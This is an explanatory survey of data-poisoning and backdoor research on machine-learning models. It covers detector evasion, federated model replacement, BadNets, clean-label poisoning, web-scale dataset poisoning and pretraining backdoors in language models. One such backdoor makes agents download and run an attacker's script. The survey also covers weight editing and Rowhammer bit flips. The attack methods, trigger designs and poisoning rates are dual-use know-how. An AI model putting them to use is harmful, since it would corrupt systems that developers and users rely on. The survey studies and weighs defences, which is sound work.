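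All of that chaff arrived within a single week. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) describe a slower attack made possible by weekly retraining. Each week the detector relearns its directions from the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged. An attacker who starts with very little chaff can get it past the current detector and into the training data for the next one, which then lets a little more through. They called this the "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up.

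In the 2008 experiments, raising the traffic volume by 5% each week for three weeks gave a 50% chance of evading detection. If the increases compound, the traffic ends up as much as 16% above its original level. The 50% is therefore not quite comparable with the 24% from one week of chaff, because the slow attacker may have used more chaff by the end. But the 2009 paper also concludes that the slow method can match the evasion rates of the sudden ones with far less chaff, though it takes longer.

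Giving the detector more directions didn't help, so Rubinstein and colleagues changed how it measures variation. Ordinary PCA looks for directions with high variance. Variance squares each deviation from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Suppose traffic on a link normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the attacker adds 100 units in a random tenth of the intervals. The standard deviation more than triples, to about 32, while the median absolute deviation rises only from 6.7 to about 7.7. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold with a distribution that allows for more large remainders than the bell curve, because real traffic produces them.

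With moderate amounts of chaff, the ordinary detector came close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE limited the attacker's gains far better, rejected more of the contaminated training data, and protected nearly all routes through the network. Without poisoning, it performed almost the same as the ordinary detector. This is good evidence for robust statistics as a defense, though it comes from one network and one kind of attack. The median is robust because most of the intervals are clean, so chaff in most of them could move it too.

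*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examined a different kind of detector, a neural network that monitors an industrial control system and trains continuously on new data. Its findings suggest that this kind is harder to move.

### Checking each step or checking the total

Another defence is to test new data before learning from it. Reject On Negative Impact, developed for spam filters, compares a model trained with a candidate example against one trained without it. The same test works for a whole batch of data.

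This catches examples that do a lot of harm at once, but a slow attacker can keep every step below the threshold. In the fraud filter example, the gang gradually raises the amount the filter will approve. Suppose the bank rejects any weekly batch that lowers accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and each of the gang's batches lowers it by 0.04. Every batch passes, and after 50 weeks the filter has lost two percentage points of accuracy. The bank misses this because it only compares each new filter with the previous week's. In general, a tolerance of $\epsilon$ per round permits a total loss of up to $T\epsilon$ over $T$ rounds.

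Comparing the filter with a fixed reference measures the total change instead. If the bank keeps last January's filter and test data, and raises an alarm when the current filter scores more than half a point below January's on that data, it will notice the drift in week 13. The test data need to stay the same too. If the bank refreshes them from recent payments, they will soon include the gang's undisputed purchases, labelled legitimate, and the drifting filter will be scored as correct for accepting them.

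If the gang moves the limit for only one kind of shop, overall accuracy may hardly change. The bank can test for this by keeping some payments that the January filter blocked, such as a $900 purchase at an unfamiliar gift-card shop, and running them through the current filter every week. But this test will only catch changes that affect the payments the bank kept.

Developers are tempted to drop a fixed reference because it goes out of date. Prices rise and customers' habits change, so even a filter that nobody has poisoned will drift away from January's. The bank therefore has to replace the reference occasionally, using data that somebody has checked in a way the gang can't influence. If the bank automatically replaces it with whatever the current filter accepts, it is again checking only one step at a time.

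### Many devices, one model

In federated learning, the incoming data are the weight changes that participants, often phones, send to the central server. In each round, a group of phones trains the current model briefly on their own data, and the server averages the resulting changes. Google has used this method for word prediction on its Gboard keyboard. The server can't inspect users' data, which stay on their phones.

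In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues first tried ordinary data poisoning, in which a malicious participant trains on poisoned examples and returns the result. This worked badly because the honest participants' updates diluted the backdoor and later rounds soon erased it. An attacker needed to take part often, and even then the poisoning was very slow.

Their alternative, *model replacement*, compensates for the averaging. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ that stays close to the current shared model $G$, then multiplies the difference before sending it. If the server gives each participant's change a weight of $1/100$, he submits

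$$G+100\,(X-G).$$

For example, to move a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, the attacker submits 32. The server adds one hundredth of the difference between 32 and 2.0, which is 0.3. When training is nearly finished, the changes from honest participants largely cancel out, so the shared model becomes almost exactly the attacker's target model, $X$.

A single malicious update could bring the backdoor's success rate close to 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. In one test, an image classifier labelled cars with racing stripes as birds. In another, a word predictor trained on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users completed certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice. Controlling eight of those users gave an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Each round used 100 participants, so the chance that it included any of the eight was about 1%, and the attacker could expect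 to be chosen only about once in the 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more participants than model replacement for the same effect. The number was 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000, according to its results section.

Model replacement is sudden, and a weight change 100 times larger than intended should be easy to spot if the server can examine each participant's update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that many federated systems prevent this with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update to the server. They added that where the server can examine individual updates, the attacker can train the model to look normal as well as to contain the backdoor, or multiply the difference by a smaller number.

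A limit on the size of each update forces the attacker to go slowly. The server scales down any update longer than some length $\tau$, and $\tau$ has the same role as the radius $r$ in the web-server detector. With 100 equally weighted participants in a round, one attacker can move the average by at most $\tau/100$. The attacker needs many rounds to move the model far, while the honest participants' updates push it the other way.

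### How many phones can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that most research on federated poisoning assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. Some attacks required control of 25% of participants, which for an app with a billion installations would be 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% realistic for data poisoning, and 0.01% for model poisoning, where the attacker has to break into the phone's software. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which at their estimate of $25 each would cost $2.5 million before any technical work. They added that an attacker with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of real systems but also a stake in the conclusion.

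They studied only availability attacks. With plain averaging and no defence, they reported these accuracies:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

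The paper calls plain averaging "highly robust", which fits the data-poisoning column better than the last column, where accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. The paper is also inconsistent about handwritten characters. Elsewhere it reports a loss of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, the reverse of the order in the table.

The attacks did so little mainly because the server chose only 25 to 50 participants per round. With 0.01% of participants malicious and 50 chosen, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may choose as many as 5,000. About 39% of rounds would then include an attacker. They also acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen model poisoning against plain averaging.

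The case is much stronger once the server uses even a simple defence. With a limit on update size, or with either of two more elaborate methods that discard unusual values, realistic attacks reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point. The size limit also takes little computation. To test slow poisoning, the researchers ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious, ten times the realistic share. The attacks had no effect on models protected by the two elaborate methods, and they reduced accuracy by less than five points when the server used the size limit.

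A loss of a few points could still matter, because the owner might never notice it. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy can't know that it would have reached 85% without the attack. The company has no trusted reference like the bank's January filter. They suggest that a competitor might want to cause this kind of damage.

Their results don't settle whether backdoors are a realistic threat. Bagdasaryan's eight participants out of 80,000 are 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. A small share of malicious phones may barely affect average accuracy but still be enough to plant a backdoor, at least if the system doesn't limit update size.

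### Why some changes last

Researchers were still arguing about federated backdoors several years later. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, cites both *Can you really backdoor federated learning?* and *Attack of the tails: Yes, you really can backdoor federated learning*. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic, because the attacker has to make large changes when training is almost complete. It describes gradual poisoning as more plausible, with several malicious participants submitting backdoored updates over many rounds. A lone attacker needs more poisoned data, which makes detection easier, and the backdoor may fade as the model keeps learning from other participants.

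How quickly a backdoor fades depends on its trigger. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor for green cars faded sooner than one for cars in front of a striped wall, probably because the honest participants had more images resembling green cars. Similarly, backdoors in the word predictor faded sooner when the trigger sentences were common than when they were unusual. Word representations made up 94% of the predictor's weights, and each participant's training changed only the representations of words in that participant's data. If nobody else's data contained the trigger words, the weights for those words stayed almost as the attacker had left them.

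Every honest request to the web-server detector pulled the average back, whichever way the attacker had pushed it. Honest data may not correct a large neural network in the same way, because it may leave the weights behind a rare trigger almost unchanged. Even a large majority of honest participants may therefore not undo the attacker's change. Federated models also often keep training after deployment, so an attacker who fails in one round can try again later.

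## How can a few training examples plant a hidden behaviour?

A few examples can plant a hidden behaviour if they share a feature that the clean data lack. Clean examples then barely affect what the model learns about that feature, and the model can learn the behaviour without getting worse at anything else. Researchers first demonstrated this on small image classifiers, with poisoning rates of around 10%. By 2025, researchers had used 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

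### Why the rest of the model stays accurate

In the bank's fraud filter, each training payment changes a feature's weight by $-\eta(p-y)x$, so a payment without the feature ($x=0$) does not change that weight. Suppose a gang makes suspicious-looking purchases with its own cards, puts the same odd marker in each reference field, and disputes none of the purchases. The filter initially gives each purchase a fraud probability of 0.95, but the label is "legitimate" ($y=0$). Each purchase therefore lowers the marker's weight, by $0.95\eta$ at first and by less as the filter learns.

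A weighted sum of about 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and a sum of 0 to 0.5. The marker's weight therefore has to fall to about −3 before the filter rates these purchases as more likely legitimate than not. With $\eta=0.1$, this takes about 40 purchases, even if no other weight changes. If the filter goes through its data once with a fixed step size, the number is the same whether the bank has ten thousand clean payments or ten million, because none of them contains the marker.

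The gang's purchases also push other weights the wrong way. Each jewellery purchase labelled "legitimate" makes jewellery look slightly safer, but the clean data contain plenty of real jewellery fraud, which pushes that weight back. The marker has to appear only in purchases labelled "legitimate", because real frauds that carried it would raise its weight again.

Training has to build a detector for a trigger out of a neural network's neurons, because the network has no ready-made weight for it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) provided the first detailed evidence that this happens.

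### BadNets

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks it on private test data. The customer specifies the architecture, so a dishonest trainer cannot hide a backdoor by adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The trainer can instead make the one network do both jobs by adding mislabelled images that contain the trigger to the training data.

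Their first test used handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that was dark in every normal image. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also trained a network to add one to any digit when the trigger was present. It did this more than 99% of the time, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a normally trained network.

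They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note. The aim was to make stop signs with a sticker register as speed-limit signs:

| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
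| Bomb picture | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracy on clean signs as comparable to an unpoisoned network's, which is fair for two of the three stickers. But the network trained with the bomb sticker was 12 points less accurate on clean speed-limit signs, and a customer with an unpoisoned network for comparison could have noticed the drop.

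Three groups of neurons inside the sign detector were active only when a sticker was present. The other neurons behaved the same with or without it. This fits the explanation above, since separate neurons for detecting the trigger can leave the network's other work unchanged.

The backdoor partly survived retraining. When a user kept the US detector's early layers and retrained the rest on Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. To get the paper's headline 25-point drop in accuracy, the attacker also had to edit the network's weights to amplify the neurons that respond to the trigger, which somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs.

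### Poisoned images with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the BadNets training data would have found stop signs labelled as speed limits. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided such wrong labels with a method called feature collision. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the network's internal description of it nearly matched that of a chosen photograph of a fish. A person would still label the altered picture "dog", but a network retrained with it tended to label the fish "dog" as well. The attack needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the fish photograph.

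In the first experiment, the developer retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network, using 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They explained that the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could accommodate any one of them. They didn't expect 100% success in general.

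When the researchers retrained every layer of a smaller network, one poisoned image no longer worked, because the retraining also changed the network's internal descriptions of images. They then used about 50 poisoned images, roughly 0.1% of the training data, and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This raised the success rate to as much as 60%.

The attacker in these experiments knew the victim's network and its starting weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended the method to networks the attacker hasn't seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) returned to the two-level problem that earlier researchers had found impractical for neural networks, and approximated the solution well enough to poison networks trained from scratch.

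### Searching the training data for outliers

Neither checking labels nor Reject On Negative Impact helps against these attacks. Another defence discards examples that lie unusually far from the others in their class. Shafahi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an attacker who could modify 3% of the training set reduced a network's accuracy by 11% despite strong defences. Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang later designed attacks to get past outlier filters. One of these attacks places the poisoned examples close together, so that they look like an ordinary cluster. Certified defences, such as a vote among models trained on separate slices of the data, don't depend on predicting the attacker's method.

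In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed a more sensitive check called *spectral signatures*. The developer trains the network, takes its internal descriptions of all examples with a given label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the examples furthest along it. If the network has neurons that respond only to the trigger, the poisoned examples should stand out in that direction.

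A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger moves poisoned examples a distance $s$ along one of them. With a share $\epsilon$ of the examples poisoned, the variance in that direction grows by

$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)s^2.$$

For $s=10$ and $\epsilon=10\%$, the increase is 9, and the direction is obvious. For $\epsilon=0.1\%$, the increase is 0.1, which would be hard to find among the ordinary variation of real data. The check is therefore much better suited to BadNets than to later attacks with tiny poisoning rates.

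### Getting poison into web-scale data

All of these experiments assumed that the attacker could get examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this assumption was realistic for datasets collected from the web.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the images. Each user downloads the images, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve a different image at the old address. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose addresses whose captions already suit the attack.

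Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests for images without serving any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

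Researchers trained an image-and-text model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, all at web addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model put a chosen picture in the attacker's category 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get a chosen picture flagged as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues then looked for signs that somebody had already tried this, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed since the dataset's release. They checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most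 altered images, and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack by this route on these two datasets, but the sample could have missed a small attack, and their similarity measure would have missed images that an attacker had altered only slightly.

Wikipedia was open to a different attack. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if an editor reverts it on the site minutes later. The English snapshots started on known dates and covered articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. About a third of reversions took longer than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and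 25.3% of articles in other languages. They made no edits, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Both problems have fairly simple defences. For image lists, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The user's software then discards any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes. However, websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can fool them. A hash also shows only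 that an image is the one the maintainer saw, which may already have been poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests that Wikipedia add articles to its snapshots in random order, or hold back each snapshot while editors finish reverting vandalism. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would increase the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### Poison that survives later training

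Language models normally train in two stages. *Pretraining* teaches them to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant, first by training it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then by making it more likely to give responses that people prefer, for instance with direct preference optimisation. Outsiders can influence web text much more easily than a developer's private post-training data, so it matters whether poison from pretraining survives post-training.

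Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They tested four attacks, three with a trigger and one without:

- When the trigger appeared, the model produced gibberish. After post-training, some models still did this for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and they behaved normally without the trigger.
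- The trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain private instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, this revealed more of the prompt than a handcrafted request to an unpoisoned model.
- The trigger was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. Post-training removed this effect, although triggered responses often became incoherent.
- With no trigger at all, the model favoured one product over another or believed a false fact, such as California being larger than Texas. This bias also survived.

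The gibberish attack still worked with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, which was a million tokens. The harmful-request attack failed, and that result is harder to interpret. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had found that backdoors can outlast safety training, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model. Zhang and colleagues suggested that their own models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour from pretraining.

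The researchers considered a poisoning rate of 0.1% practical. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the type of training data they used, and an attacker might be able to edit 6.5% of Wikipedia, which is a little under 0.3% of the total. But for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, 0.1% is ten billion tokens, which is a lot of text to write and hide. If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the data, larger training sets make their work harder.

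### The 250-document study

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and trained some of the smaller models on half or twice that amount as well. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

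Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. An increase of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant the output had visibly turned to gibberish.

With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. As a share of the training data, this is

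$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}}\approx0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}}\approx0.00016\%$$

for the smallest and largest models. If the attack had required a constant share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

They found the same pattern in other settings. In one, they kept training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In another, they fine-tuned a safety-trained chatbot to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

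The fraud-filter calculation suggests one reason, since clean data without the trigger do little to counteract it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may compensate for any remaining dilution. They didn't establish which effect matters more.

The study supports a narrower claim than "250 documents can poison any model". Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and it does little damage unless somebody supplies the trigger. The largest model was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their pretrained models through full post-training, so they don't know how many of the backdoors would have survived it. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so 250 isn't a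 measured threshold.

### Extensions in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address two of these gaps, the harmless payload and the missing post-training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their models were agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned only the pretraining data, 100 billion tokens of web text, and then gave the models clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

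They compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake note about a software update. The prose documents worked much better. They suggest that clean post-training overwrites an imitated response but not a stated "fact", though they didn't test this explanation directly.

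They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could appear on that company's computers without any help from the attacker. With 0.1% of the data poisoned by prose documents, these shares of triggered prompts produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts:

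| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts is reasonable for a patient attacker, but a single attempt succeeds less often. The file-path trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

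A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare characters, and the largest model then produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact figure means little. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier study. A similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in that study but had only a marginal effect here, after full post-training and with a more complicated behaviour to learn, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure of 250 documents to attacks of this kind.

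Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections as a way to poison training data. They found comments on 3.4% of about 180,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to select training data. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

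At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Only about 6,500 of those pages (3.4%) would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but the comparison with the 250-document study is loose. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in that study, and their estimate assumes the attacker could post on every page that has comments.

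They also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor. The bias appeared at every size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping more. The results might differ because a general preference has no rare trigger to shield it from clean data. But the studies also used different model sizes and training methods, so the effect of model size remains unsettled.

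*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with general damage rather than backdoors. Its experiments add gibberish or unexpected French translations to the training data and measure how well models of four sizes still predict clean text.

### Filtering and provenance

Developers already filter web text for quality, which stops some poison. Zhang and colleagues thought a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish, and a toxicity filter might catch some examples of harmful answers. They expected false facts and product recommendations in fluent English to get through most filters. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the false or biased claims intact.

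Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, works against an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times. But it did not affect whether the comments survived in Graf and colleagues' simulation. An attacker can also use a language model to vary the text, as Hu and colleagues did by combining 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles.

Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to plant more poisoned documents. If it catches 99% of them, an attacker who needs 250 in the training data has to plant 25,000. But the filter has to recognise them, and Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this can be very difficult. They taught a language model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. To do this, they used specially optimised text that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted to help dataset owners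 prove that somebody had trained on their data, but a developer who searched the data for the secret prompt or response would find neither.

Because filters miss things, Hu and colleagues recommend considering each document's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and who could have changed it. A developer can give more weight to trusted sources and less to anonymous web pages, but this loses some of the variety that makes web text useful. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before running them, since the command has to appear whatever the trigger was. Developers can also search the finished model for triggers, which is called trigger inversion.

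Provenance records also help after an attack is discovered, because the developer can use them to find other documents from the same source. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing the model itself may mean retraining it from scratch.

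## How can a model's weights be altered directly?

Anyone who can write to a finished model's file, or disturb the memory that holds it, can change the model's behaviour without touching the training data. The change can be as large as retraining several layers or as small as flipping one bit. Data filters won't catch it. An attacker with a copy of the model can check that a backdoor works before anybody uses it, and can also lock the backdoor with a cryptographic key, which is impossible for an attacker who controls only the labels of some training examples.

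### Retraining without the original data

The attacker in BadNets trained the network himself. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who downloads a trained network, alters it and republishes it. Developers often publish a network without its training data, so this attacker has to work without that data. Training on other pictures instead doesn't work well. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a face recogniser, the trigger worked on 99% of the new faces but only 36% of the faces in the original data.

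They solved this by deriving both the trigger and the training data from the network itself. They first chose a region of the picture for the trigger and a well-connected neuron in a middle layer, then adjusted the pixels in that region until the neuron responded strongly. In one case its value rose from 0 to 107. Next they made a substitute picture for each person the network could recognise, starting from an average face and adjusting it until the network identified it as that person with high confidence. These pictures rarely looked like the person, but they worked as training data. Finally, they retrained the layers after the chosen neuron on two copies of each picture, one plain and labelled with the right name, the other containing the trigger and labelled with the name the attacker chose.

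| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Triggered inputs given the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% |
| Speech recognition | 99.0% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% |

A fifth network steered a simulated car. A billboard with the trigger raised the network's steering error from 0.018 to 0.393, and the car left the road.

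Three of the four networks in the table lost about three points of accuracy, which a user could notice by comparing them with the originals. But the attacker can also add the public test data to the retraining. When Liu and colleagues did this, the altered networks scored as well as the originals or better, by up to 7.9 points, so a user who chose by test score might prefer the backdoored one. They ran the attack on a laptop and say it takes less than a day. But by their timings, just generating the face data took 5,000 minutes, or three and a half days, though the other four networks took about seven hours or less.

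Tang, Du and colleagues later added backdoors to models without retraining them (*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020).

### Editing a single fact

An attacker who wants to change only one of a language model's beliefs can calculate the change directly. Inside the model, a weight matrix $W$ turns a vector $k$, which might represent the first person on the Moon, into another vector $Wk$, which leads to the answer. To get a different output $v$, the attacker can replace $W$ with

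$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, and any input at right angles to $k$ gives the same output as before. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) refines this formula to change the outputs for typical inputs as little as possible. According to Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics*, ROME's designers intended it for beneficial uses.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They wanted to show how easily somebody could distribute such a model. ROME edits matrices in GPT-J-6B that have about 67 million weights each, so changing one matrix affects about 1% of the model, mostly by tiny amounts. Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025) reports a 0.1% difference in accuracy on standard benchmarks. A small difference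 is expected because a general benchmark has few, if any, questions about Moon landings.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of the real developer's name, EleutherAI. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but not that the model would give false answers. Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* reported that a Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that models need more scrutiny and suggested safer file formats. Safer formats stop a model file from running hidden code when a user opens it. They wouldn't have stopped PoisonGPT, which had altered weights but no hidden code.

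### Flipping bits in memory

Some attacks change the weights in memory and leave the file on disk unaltered. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In an attack called *Rowhammer*, the attacker rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of cells, which can drain the charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. The attacker typically has to run a program on the same machine as the model, and the damage disappears when the owner reloads the weights from disk.

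Flipping a single bit can change a weight greatly because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 32,768, while flipping the lowest digit bit changes it by about 0.1%.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large models. The researchers found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000 and tried four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four landed on the highest exponent bit of a weight, and either one alone reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two landed on mantissa bits and had almost no effect. The researchers couldn't choose which weight to hit, so they tried up to 50 positions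 and reported the largest drop in accuracy, though eight attempts were usually enough.

This was a very conspicuous availability attack. The attacker and the victim had to take turns on the same processor with error correction switched off. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other NVIDIA processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080. Error correction is optional on the A6000 and would have repaired these single flips, but it made machine learning programs 3 to 10% slower and used 6.5% of the memory.

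Planting a backdoor takes more precision, because the attacker has to flip particular bits. *TBT* (2019) introduced this kind of attack on deployed models, using several flips. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) needed only one. Across several image datasets, their backdoors had an average success rate of 99.6% and reduced ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.06%. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li et al. (2025) also used a single flip to plant backdoors in quantized models, which store weights with fewer bits, with 98.9% success and no average loss of accuracy.

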